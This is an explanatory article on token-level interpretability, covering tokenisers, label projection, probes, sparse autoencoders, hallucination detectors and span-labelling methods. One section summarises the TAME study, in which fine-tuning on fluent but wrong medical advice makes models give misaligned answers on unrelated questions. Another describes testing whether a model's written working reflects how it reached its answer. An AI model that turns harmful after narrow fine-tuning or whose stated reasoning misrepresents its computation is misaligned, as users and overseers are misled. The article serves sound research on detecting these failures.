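# Annotation quality and tokenisation problems in token-level interpretability studies

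## How studies tie a model's behaviour to single tokens

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. Many tokens are whole words, many are fragments of words, and a few are only part of a character. Token-level interpretability research tries to identify the tokens where a model shows some behaviour, such as inventing a fact or slipping into the wrong language, and the signals inside the network that go with it. Researchers use the results to build monitors that flag problems while a model is still writing, and to test ideas about what causes the behaviour.

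These studies depend on token labels, which are values, usually 1 or 0, that record whether a token belongs to the behaviour under study. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, normally marks spans in ordinary text, meaning continuous stretches of characters. A program then converts the spans into token labels. This conversion is called label projection.

Labelling whole responses takes less work than labelling tokens, and it is good enough for short answers, since a one-sentence reply to a trivia question is usually either right or wrong. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that long answers mix correct and invented details. If a 100-token answer contains one invented name ten tokens long, labelling the whole answer as invented would mislabel the other 90 tokens. Token labels also let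 a detector react mid-sentence. Obeso and colleagues built one that halts the model and substitutes "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passes a threshold.

Some behaviours can't be traced to single tokens. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted traits such as formality and cheerfulness in a model's training data and tried several ways of keeping the model from learning them. Filtering out tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits than changing the prompt, the reward or the model's internal state. Formality is a property of a whole reply, so anyone who labels particular tokens as formal is assuming, before collecting any data, that the trait is located in them.

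### How a tokeniser cuts text

A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens, and the usual method for building one comes from machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) needed a fixed vocabulary that could represent any word, so they adapted a data-compression method called byte-pair encoding. The procedure first splits every word in a training corpus into single characters and adds an end-of-word mark. It then counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its target size. Their toy corpus has four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merge joins "r" to the end mark, the next two build "lo" and then "low", and the fourth builds a word-final "er". The word "lower", which is not in the corpus, is then split into two tokens,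 "low" and "er". The second token looks like an English suffix, but the procedure created it based only on frequency.

*Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026) states that virtually all current large language models use this method. Modern versions first split text into rough words using a fixed pattern. Within each word, they start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and ordinary merges cannot cross the boundaries between words. Training produces an ordered list of merges, which the tokeniser then applies in order to new text.

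How a tokeniser splits text depends on its training corpus, splitting pattern and vocabulary size. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens varied all three in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025). They give the example of "doing", which may be one token while the informal "doin" is split into "do" and "in". Vocabularies range from about 30,000 tokens in some single-language models to about 128,000 in Llama 3 and 200,000 in GPT-4o. The same sentence therefore has different numbers of tokens in different models, and within one model the average number of tokens per word differs between languages.

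Per-token figures are hard to compare across tokenisers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show this with untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ the same probability. The average error per token is then $\log V$, so the model with the smallest vocabulary scores best. The share of tokens that an annotator marked as hallucinated also has a token count as its denominator, so it shifts with the tokeniser in a similar way.

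Spaces cause a smaller but very common problem. GPT-4o's splitting pattern, which Schmidt and colleagues analyse branch by branch, attaches a space to the word after it, so "a mat" becomes "a" and " mat". An opening parenthesis can join the next word in the same way. Numbers are an exception, because the pattern splits " 12" into a lone space and "12", and "1234567" into "123", "456" and "7". An annotator who marks the word "mat" has marked three characters of a four-character token, so the study needs a rule for whether that token counts as marked. In program code, token boundaries also may not match the names and operators that the programming language's grammar defines.

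Scores can be assigned to the wrong word for the same reason. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 XL splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so it gives "ron" a high probability after " mat", which leaves less for " in". This raises the surprisal of " in" (its negative log probability), although the odd word is "mat". Reading surprisal token by token would therefore attribute part of the oddness of "mat" to "in". Oh and Schuler correct for this by counting each space's probability towards the word before it.

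A tokeniser can split a single character into several tokens. The standard encoding, UTF-8, stores an unaccented English letter as one byte and a character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Sanskrit, as three. If the training corpus contained too little Devanagari for the right merges to form, every character takes three tokens, as *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) explains. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the vocabulary cl100k_base, where the first letter of the *Rigveda* takes two tokens, the first of which encodes no character. Merging can also produce tokens that join the end of one character to the start of the next. Annotators can't mark part of a character, so labels on such tokens always come from a conversion rule.

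### Activations, probes, features and attributions

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands long, called the token's activation or hidden state. The activation depends on the earlier text as well as the token itself, so it differs at "bank" between "river bank" and "savings bank".

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. The linear probe of Obeso and colleagues has the form

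$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the activation at token $i$, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. With an activation of only two numbers, $(2, -1)$, weights $(1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the sum is $2 - 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until the outputs match the token labels as closely as possible, so a systematic mistake in the labels becomes part of what the probe detects.

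Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels at the start. An SAE is a second network that rebuilds a model's activations out of a large stock of directions, only a few of which are active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, gives the activity of feature $i$ on an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

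This is a weighted sum like the probe's, with negative values set to zero. Researchers name a feature afterwards by looking at the text on which it is active. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) show a feature that is active on tokens about sports statistics, taken from a model that sorts news articles by topic. To check that description, someone has to label tokens and look for ones about sports statistics on which the feature is inactive, and unrelated ones on which it is active. Once a feature has a name, researchers use it much as they use a probe. Bhalla and colleagues treat the outputs of both as scores for whether a text expresses a concept.

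A token attribution is the stronger claim that particular tokens carry or cause a behaviour. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied replies in which Llama3-8B drifts out of the user's language, mostly into English. They call the first token in the unintended language the confusion point. To test whether that token matters, they located it with an automatic language detector and replaced it with the token that a multilingual version of the model produced for the same prompt. Averaged over 15 languages, the share of replies with every line in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. It rose from 34% to 86% for Italian, but only from 8% to 37% for Hindi. The multilingual model itself reached 96.8%.

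Because the experiment intervenes on the token, it is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. One token evidently influences much of what follows, though a good deal of the confusion remains after the swap. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that in Qwen3-8B the wrong-language token was the model's top choice at 56.74% of confusion points, while a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. Both results rely on a detector to locate the switch, so if the detector is off by one token, the behaviour is attributed to the wrong token.

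### From text to a finding

Most token-level studies follow roughly the same steps, and the work of Obeso and colleagues on invented names, dates and citations includes all of them.

The researchers took 2,280 fact-seeking prompts from the existing LongFact set, added about ten times as many of their own, and had each model under study write long answers. The main risk at this stage is that the text won't cover everything the probe needs to learn. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however much short-answer data the researchers added. (An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A collection entirely in English prose has a similar weakness, because it gives a probe no examples of Turkish or Python that it should leave unflagged.

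Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then marked each entity and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The team counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true but obscure fact can get the same label as an invented one. Most plain labelling mistakes enter at this step. When the team planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 729 of 904 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. A human who independently checked 50 spans agreed with Claude on 84%, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

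The team then projected the spans onto tokens, giving every token inside a span that span's label and every token outside all spans a 0. This step can shift a span by a character or a token. The team also discarded any span it could not confidently match to the original text, so the tokens of a discarded hallucination would count as negative examples. Even a correctly placed span can be too wide. In "born in 2002", for example, the only wrong token may be the final "02".

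Training then had to cope with labels of that kind. The probe minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

where BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label, $y_i$ is the label of token $i$ and $y_s$ that of span $s$. The first sum runs over all tokens and gives those inside spans a weight $w_i$ of 10, since background tokens greatly outnumber them. The second looks only at the highest score in each span. Over the course of training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later needs only one high score in a hallucinated span. Errors at this step come from whatever else separates the two groups of tokens, such as their wording or position, because the probe can lower its penalty by using that instead.

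The next step, aggregation, turns token scores into one score for a span or a response. Suppose four tokens score 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The maximum is 0.9, the mean is 0.35 and the last token's score is 0.2, so only the maximum exceeds a detection threshold of 0.5. Obeso and colleagues use the maximum over the span. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the mean over all tokens, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares the mean, the maximum, the last token and a weighted sum.

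None of these methods is best everywhere. The research group EleutherAI found that probes on the mean activation generally beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets and generally lost to them on another. Fitting a direction with one method and applying it with another is riskier. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token did worse in every case when the experimenters applied it to all tokens and took the maximum. Activations at earlier tokens have different averages and a different spread. The experimenters did not test a direction fitted on all tokens.

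### Reading the numbers in a finding

The last step is to state a result, usually as one of a handful of measures. Suppose a detector has gone through 100 tokens, ten of which truly belong to invented facts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not hallucinated | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of tokens that truly show the behaviour, here 10%. Recall is the share of those that the detector catches, 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 8 of 17, or 47%. F1 combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) as $2PR/(P+R)$, which here is 0.59. The nine wrong flags are false positives, and the false positive rate is 9 of 90, or 10%. Accuracy is of little use at this base rate because the detector gets 89 tokens right, while a detector that never flags anything would get 90.

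AUROC is the probability that a random positive token scores above a random negative one. The table has 10 positive and 90 negative tokens, which make $10 \times 90 = 900$ pairs. If the detector outputs only "flag" or "no flag", the positive token scores higher in $8 \times 81 = 648$ pairs and ties in 234. Counting each tie as half gives $765/900 = 0.85$. The calculation is the same for graded scores, but there are fewer ties.

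Base rates affect these measures very differently. If recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, but only 10 tokens in 1,000 are hallucinated, the detector catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 non-hallucinated tokens. Precision then falls from 47% to about 7%, while AUROC stays at 0.85.

Obeso and colleagues report AUROC and recall at a 10% false positive rate, both computed over entities, not tokens. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 and caught 65% of hallucinated entities. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how far their meanings diverge, reached 0.71 and 39%. When training also made small changes to the model itself, the probe reached 0.90 and 72%. The test labels came from the same annotator as the training labels, so an AUROC of 0.87 measures agreement with an annotator that missed about a fifth of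 the planted errors.

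## What a token label claims

Suppose a model outputs "born in 2002" for a novelist born in 2005. An annotator marks the phrase as hallucinated, and label projection puts a 1 on each of the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02". As in the example from Obeso and colleagues in the previous section, only "02" is wrong, but the dataset gives "in" and "02" the same label. A reader can interpret either label in three ways.

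One reading of a token label is that the token lies inside a span an annotator marked. This is true of all four tokens, and anyone can check it against the annotation.

A token label can also mean that the token carries signal, so that the model's activation there helps to distinguish a hallucinated case from a correct one. Nobody can determine this by reading the text. A language model picks each token from the activation at the previous token, so uncertainty between "02" and "05" may appear at the preceding "20", which is correct. It may also appear at "02" or at the words that follow.

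On the last reading, the label claims that the token makes the statement false or causes something the model does later. Replacing "02" with "05" corrects the sentence, but so does replacing "in" with "after", so the test needs a rule about which replacements count. The result also depends on the correct year and the tokeniser. If the correct year were 1987, "20" would be wrong too, and GPT-4o's tokeniser splits 2002 into "200" and "2".

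Membership is the cheapest of these to record. Signal and cause each need an experiment.

### Why Obeso and colleagues label entities

Earlier fact-checking systems rewrote a model's answer as a list of short claims and checked each one. The rewritten claims don't line up with the original tokens, and a checker has to wait for a sentence to end before it can extract them. Entities such as names, dates and citations have clearer boundaries, and a system can look them up as soon as they appear. Obeso and colleagues also argue that false claims typically contain an invented or misused entity, so a detector for entities should catch most false claims.

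The additions to LongFact include 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, 500 biographies, about 1,000 requests for referenced answers and 500 questions on landmark US court cases. To draw out entities, each prompt ended with a request for as many names, numbers and dates as possible. Claude, the annotator, was told to copy word for word the shortest span that holds each entity ("Sarah Chen", not "Dr. Sarah Chen from MIT"). Discarding spans that don't match the answer also removes text that Claude invented, such as a $5 million investment in Facebook that the answer had never mentioned.

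An entity counted as supported only if it existed and was correct in its sentence. The name of a real institution can therefore be labelled 1 if it is wrong in its sentence.

The spans are often wider than the instructions allow. A random sample of 50 includes "since 2013", "four children together" and "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The median span is five tokens long, but a tenth are about 13 tokens or longer. Long spans often come from relational errors, in which the entities are real but the connection between them is false. If the person in the last example never joined the Academy, no single token is the error, and the 1 on each token can only mean that the token belongs to the span. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that such spans stretch their definition of an entity.

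### How the loss searches a span

The loss from the previous section adds a per-token penalty to a penalty on each span's highest score. Two possible probes illustrate how these penalties differ on the incorrect span "born in 2002". A sharp probe scores the span's four tokens 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and a flat probe scores all four 0.9.

| | Per-token penalty | Span-maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
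| Sharp probe | 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32 | 0.11 |
| Flat probe | 4 × 0.11 = 0.42 | 0.11 |

The per-token term penalises the sharp probe 15 times as heavily as the other probe, even though the sharp probe's scores match the real error better. The span-maximum term penalises both probes equally.

The correct spans push the score on "born" down. In a correct "born in 1950", the span-maximum term penalises the highest score wherever it falls, so every token has to stay low, and a probe that reacts to the words "born in" is penalised. But if the activation at "born" already differs between correct and incorrect spans, for example because the model stores no birth date for this person, nothing in the loss moves the high score to "02". The term trains the probe to give a high score to a token with a usable signal, which may not be the token with the error.

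The mixing weight $\omega$ rises gradually because the span-maximum term alone would be a poor way to start training. That term adjusts only one token per span, and in an untrained probe the highest-scoring token is arbitrary.

The weight of 10 on entity tokens offsets the large number of background tokens. It also limits the harm from hallucinations that the annotator missed, which count as background. A score of 0.9 on one of those tokens gives a loss of 2.3, compared with 23 for a token of a supported entity. When $\omega$ reaches 1, background tokens drop out of the loss, which then no longer penalises high scores on them.

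### What the probe results establish

For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC is 0.87 with the linear probe and 0.90 with LoRA adapters (small trainable additions to the model's layers). Both figures use the highest score in each annotated entity, so they would be the same if the peak in every wrong span fell on a word like "born". To the extent that the labels are right, the figures are good evidence of a signal somewhere in the span, but they don't show where in the span it is. Adapters also change the activations, so only the linear probe shows that the information was already in the model's activations.

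These figures exclude false alarms on ordinary words, which matter when the probe can interrupt an answer at any token. Obeso and colleagues tried this on short factual questions with a threshold of 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Correct answers therefore fell from about 21% of all questions to about 10%.

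Two other results help show what the probe detects. Solutions to maths problems contain no entities to label, yet the linear probe's highest token score in a solution separated correct solutions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.86. When the team ran adapter probes on the activations of a model reading text that other models had written, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model figure. Most of the signal is evidently available to a model that only reads the text, so a high score on "02" is better evidence that the sentence is doubtful than that the writing model was unsure when it wrote it.

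### Where in a span the signal lies

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) measures how detectable hallucinated tokens are at each position in a span, using signals computed from the model's output probabilities. The first token was the easiest to detect, with an AUROC near 0.8 for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The signals detected later tokens only slightly better than chance. A likely reason is that a model has many ways to begin an invented name but few ways to finish it.

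In "born in 2002" the error comes last, so an average over many spans describes this span poorly. Which token counts as first also depends on where the annotator began marking. If one annotator starts at "born" and another at "2002", their spans have different first tokens.

Span length also affects AUROC, which averages over all positive tokens. Suppose the first token of each span gets an AUROC of 0.80 and later tokens get 0.52. Spans of five tokens then give 0.58 overall, and spans of 27 tokens give 0.53, although the signal at the start is equally strong. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) labels the start of each hallucinated span differently from its continuation, which lets a study score the two separately. Its TinyLlama test set has 707 starts and 18,288 continuation tokens, so its spans do average about 27 tokens. Those in its SmolLM2 set average 12.

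Some detectors adjust their scores to look more like span annotations. *CORTEX* (2026) describes one for answers based on retrieved documents. It scores each token and then smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label, as they do when people mark spans. On "born in 2002" this would spread a high score from "02" back over "born in". That is correct if the label marks membership in a span, but it hides where the error is. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trains on the LongFact annotations with a loss that balances token accuracy, consistency within a span and sparsity.

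An annotator can also mark only the decisive tokens. In an informal experiment with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a researcher generated answers containing one false fact, such as London being the capital of France, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to label exactly the tokens that made each answer false. The researcher discarded examples where Haiku skipped tokens or marked none, which left about 100. A logistic-regression probe trained on these mostly scored high on the wrong word and low elsewhere, though it missed the wrong word in some answers. Probes trained on the average activation or on the last token gave much more diffuse scores.

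The token-trained probe was also better at classifying whole statements as true or false, but it was tested on a different set of statements, so the comparison is rough. It did worse on a handful of statements in another format. Claude wrote all the text, so the scores can't show that Qwen intended to state a falsehood. The researcher also didn't test whether a probe fits the labels equally well when every label is shifted by one token. If it did, the fit would be weak evidence of where the falsehood lies.

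Some errors can't be detected from the activation at the wrong word. "The human heart has two" may continue with "atria", which is true, or with "chambers", which is false. The activation at "two" comes before that choice, so a label of 1 there requires the probe to use information that doesn't exist yet.

### Separate probes for the span and the verdict

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) uses two probes on Gemma-3-12B. A localisation probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it. A classification probe then takes all of an entity's tokens together and estimates the probability that the entity is hallucinated.

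Pairwise labels distinguish adjacent entities. For example, an annotator might mark the name and the year in "Marie Curie 1903" as separate entities. If the tokens are "Marie", "Curie", "19" and "03", membership labels would be 1, 1, 1, 1, which looks like a single entity. The pairwise labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, and the 0 on "19" marks the start of the second entity. However, an entity of only one token gets no positive pairwise label, so it looks like background.

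The classification probe doesn't need labels on individual tokens to reach its verdict. It can rely on "02" in one entity and combine several words in another, which suits relational errors better, but it has to wait until the entity is complete.

Gemini 2.5 Pro checked every entity twice with web search to produce the verdicts. The team recorded "Insufficient Information" when the two checks disagreed. Of almost 5 million entities, 22.9% were "Not Supported" and 11.6% were "Insufficient Information". Prasad and colleagues count only "Not Supported" entities as hallucinations when they evaluate the detector. Obeso and colleagues count both groups, and applying their rule to the same verdicts would raise the share of hallucinations from 22.9% to 34.5%.

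The classification probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on spans that Gemini supplied. In actual use, the localisation probe supplied the spans, and the underlying model had been trained further. With corrections inserted into the text as the model wrote, 85% of flags were correct, and the system caught 56% of hallucinations. Precision and recall aren't directly comparable with AUROC, and both the spans and the model had changed, so the effect of imperfect localisation alone on performance remains unknown.

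### Training tokens that cause a behaviour

A token in the training data can also cause behaviour that appears much later. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow, flawed data makes it behave harmfully on unrelated questions. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the training tokens that cause it. They used 6,849 medical questions with fluent but incorrect answers (409,330 answer tokens in total) and a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had already fine-tuned on such data.

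Their score for answer token $y_i$ is the amount by which fine-tuning raised its log-probability, given the question $x$ and the earlier part of the answer:

$$s_i = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

A token whose probability rose from 2% to 10% scores $\log 5$, or about 1.61. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total positive score. Words of reassurance and certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were much more common among the highest-scoring tokens than in the data as a whole. Few of these tokens were medical terms.

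So far this only describes what the fine-tuning changed. To test for cause, Masud and Parvez trained three fresh copies of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same text. One copy learned from every token, one excluded the highest-scoring 40% of tokens from the loss, and one excluded a random 40%. The excluded tokens stayed in the text as context. Each copy then answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. They repeated the procedure with Qwen models.

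| Training condition | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% skipped | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% skipped | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The drop is large in both families, which is good evidence that the highest-scoring 40% contains something the behaviour depends on. But that mask removed about 164,000 tokens at once, so the experiment can't confirm a causal label on any one of them.

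It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the choice of tokens and how much from weaker training. High-scoring tokens tend to be ones to which the original model gave low probability, with a correlation of 0.68 between score and surprisal in Llama. These tokens contribute more to the loss, so skipping them removes more training than skipping a random set of the same size. To partly address this, Masud and Parvez measured perplexity on held-out answers, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. Compared with random skipping, perplexity was 3.7 times as high on the words of certainty but only 1.3 times as high on medical terms, so the model had evidently still learned much of the medical content. Skipping random tokens with equally low probabilities would be a more direct control, which they leave to future work.

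Masud and Parvez suggest that confident wording causes the harm, but they have weaker evidence for this than for the effect of the mask. When they compared tokens of similar rarity, words of certainty were still over-represented in Llama, but most of the excess disappeared in Qwen. They also ran each training condition only once, on a single kind of bad advice.

In "born in 2002", a label of this kind would record whether learning to predict "02" contributes to some later behaviour, regardless of whether the date is false. In the medical data, terms for the subject of the wrong advice often scored low.

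### Labels defined by an intervention

The language-confusion experiment in the previous section swapped the first wrong-language token to test its effect on the text that followed. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use a test of this type to define a label. They wanted to know whether a model that writes out its reasoning uses it.

In one task, a model multiplies two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and adding them. For 62 × 79, these are 558 and 4,340, which sum to 4,898. The experimenters raise or lower one partial product by a random amount between 1 and 9 and let the model write the sum again. If they change 558 to 561 and the model writes 4,901, it has used the displayed number. If it still writes 4,898, it has probably recalled the answer. They test each partial product separately and count a case as positive if the sum reflects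 the change in at least one test.

The researchers then train a probe to predict this label from the activation at the token just before the sum. The intervention acts on the partial product, but the probe reads a later position, so the cause and the signal are at different tokens. The label describes the whole calculation, and the researchers chose which token to attach it to.

To test whether the probe detects more than whether the model will be right, Hong and colleagues compared calculations that followed the working to a wrong answer with ones that recalled a correct answer. The first group had the higher average probe score in Qwen3-8B (0.585 against 0.340) and in Gemma-2-9B (0.595 against 0.496). This suggests that the probe does detect more than correctness, though the gap in Gemma is modest.

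A second method checks whether the model attends to the partial products while writing the sum. It agreed with the corruption test on 73% of cases for Llama, 65% for Qwen and 78% for Gemma. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because about 66% of Qwen's cases were positive in the corruption test, so labelling every case positive would have agreed about as often. The experimenters had also used the corruption labels to choose which parts of the attention mechanism to look at.

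Further training provides better evidence. Hong and colleagues rewarded models when the written working matched the probe's reading of the internal calculation. In the multiplication cases where the match improved, inserting a wrong partial product changed the output 29% of the time before this training and 72% afterwards. The probe's reading therefore tracks a real change in how the model gets its answers, although counting any change in the output is a looser standard than requiring the sum to follow the inserted change exactly.

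The corruption test can't fully show how the model got its answer in the original calculation. A model might both add the partial products and recall the answer. The two methods normally agree, so changing a number shows only which one determines the output when they conflict. A negative label is also ambiguous. If the model writes 4,903 after the change to 561, it may have used the new number and added incorrectly, but it gets the same 0 as if it had not used the number.

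## Turning marked passages into token labels

To label each token as inside or outside a marked span, a program has to find the marked passage in the text and apply a rule for tokens that lie partly inside it. Errors at this stage are easy to overlook because the labels can end up on the wrong tokens even when the annotator marked the passage correctly.

### From a quotation to tokens

Suppose a model writes "He met Sarah Chen from MIT." An annotator finds that no such person exists and returns the quotation "Sarah Chen". The program searches the text for those ten characters and records where they begin and end. If it counts from 0 and excludes the end position, as many programming languages do, the span runs from 7 to 17.

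The tokeniser can report each token's position in the same way. " Sarah", with the space attached, runs from 6 to 12, and " Chen" runs from 12 to 17. Both sets of positions have to be in the same unit. The letter "é" is normally one character but two bytes, so if the tokeniser reports bytes and the annotation uses characters, every span after the name "José" is off by one.

The program then counts how many characters each token shares with the span. For a token that runs from $u$ to $v$ and a span that runs from $b$ to $e$, the number is

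$$o = \max\big(0,\ \min(v, e) - \max(u, b)\big)$$

For " Sarah" this is $12 - 7 = 5$, so five of its six characters are inside the span and only the space is outside.

Whether " Sarah" gets a 1 depends on the rule. The any-overlap rule gives a 1 to every token with $o > 0$. The majority rule requires more than half of the token's characters to be inside the span, and full containment requires all of them. The table shows what happens if the annotator also copied the space after "Chen", which extends the span to 18.

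| Token | Position | Characters inside | Any overlap | Majority | Full containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " met" | 2–6 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| " Sarah" | 6–12 | 5 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| " Chen" | 12–17 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| " from" | 17–22 | 1 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The any-overlap rule labels three tokens, but only two belong to the name, so token precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. Full containment labels only " Chen", so precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. Removing the stray space wouldn't change the full-containment result. The tokeniser attaches each space to the next word, so the token for a span's first word usually starts before the span, and full containment drops that word from almost every span.

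The majority rule is right in this case, but it can tie. If the annotator marks the word "a" and the token is " a", half of the token is marked. Trimming spaces from the ends of both the quotation and the tokens before comparing them solves all these cases. Trimming doesn't help when a boundary falls inside a word or number. If an annotator marks "02" in "2002" and the tokens are "200" and "2", the any-overlap rule labels both tokens and the other rules label only "2".

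None of these rules can label an omission. If a sentence is false because the word "not" is missing, there are no characters to mark, so $o$ is 0 for every token.

### What a boundary error costs

One extra token reduces the precision of an $n$-token span to $n/(n+1)$. That is 50% for one token, 67% for two, 83% for five (the median length in the data of Obeso and colleagues) and 93% for 13. If the whole span shifts by one token, precision and recall both fall to $(n-1)/n$, which is 50% for a two-token name. Boundary errors therefore lower scores most for short names and numbers.

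When the test set has faulty labels, the labelling errors are counted as the detector's errors. A detector that flags exactly " Sarah" and " Chen" has a recall of only 2/3 if the labels also include " from". Obeso and colleagues score each span by its highest token score, which is less sensitive to this problem because an extra token matters only if it has the highest score.

Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) chose the any-overlap rule in *LEMON* to avoid dropping tokens at the edges of a hallucinated phrase, accepting some extra positive labels in return. LEMON monitors a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, for signs of hallucination. It scores windows of eight tokens and counts a window as hallucinated if any token in it is. An extra token at the end of a span usually falls in a window that is already positive, but about one time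 in eight it falls in the next window and makes that whole window positive. Most small boundary errors therefore don't change the window labels, but the monitor can't identify which tokens in a window are hallucinated.

### How language models point at text

A human annotator can select a passage with a cursor, but a language model has to mark it by writing text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) groups the methods for doing this into tagging, indexing and matching. With tagging, the model copies the whole text and puts tags around the marked passages. With indexing, it gives each passage's start and end positions, such as 7 and 17. With matching, it quotes each passage and a program searches for the quotation.

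Tagging and matching depend on exact copying, but language models tend to correct typos, capitalisation and factual errors as they copy. Indexing depends on counting characters, which is hard for a model that reads tokens. Matching is also ambiguous when a quotation occurs more than once in the text.

Tagging also requires a lot of output for long texts. In the output formats that Semin and colleagues used, a text of $n$ characters with $m$ spans of average length $\ell$ takes about $n + 28m$ characters to tag and $13 + m(29 + \ell)$ to match. For a 3,000-character answer with five 25-character spans, tagging takes 3,140 characters and matching takes 283. This difference helps explain why builders of hallucination datasets usually ask for quotations.

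The researchers compared the methods on four tasks:

- finding names of people, organisations and places in 13 languages;
- finding grammatical errors in texts by learners of English;
- finding errors in translations from English into nine languages;
- looking up patterns in about 100 random English words, for example every word pair ending in "dry" that does not follow "house".

In the lookup task, the same string often occurs several times by design. A missing word in the grammar task leaves nothing to quote, so the matching prompts had the model quote the preceding word instead. The table gives GPT-5-mini's character-level F1 in percent. A passage counts only if the model also gave it the right category.

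| Method | Names | Grammar | Translation | Pattern lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 74.3 | 37.4 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
| Indexing | 38.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 48.8 |
| Indexing, with positions written into the input | 78.9 | 27.1 | 11.3 | 83.2 |
| Matching | 79.0 | 22.4 | 12.1 | 48.4 |
| Matching with an occurrence number | 79.5 | 26.7 | 12.3 | 76.4 |

Raw indices worked badly on every task, and some fell in the middle of words or outside the text. Writing the position before each word of the input fixed most of these problems for GPT-5-mini, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B's score on names rose only from 19.1 to 33.7. Semin and colleagues suggest that the inserted numbers make the text harder for a model to understand.

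Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering also raised its score for raw indices on names to 69.8, and in some cases the model numbered the characters one by one. However, it sometimes hit the limit of 16,384 tokens before giving an answer. On grammatical errors, its score for raw indices fell from 10.4 to 6.7.

An occurrence number identifies which copy of a string the model is marking, such as the second "2002". On the lookup task, it added roughly 30 to 50 points, depending on the model. It made almost no difference on names, which seldom repeat within a short passage. The gain for long factual answers is probably somewhere in between. A biography may mention 2002 twice, first correctly as the year of a prize and then wrongly as a year of birth. If the annotator marks the birth year but quotes only "2002", a program that takes the first match will label the prize year instead, producing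 both a false positive and a missed error.

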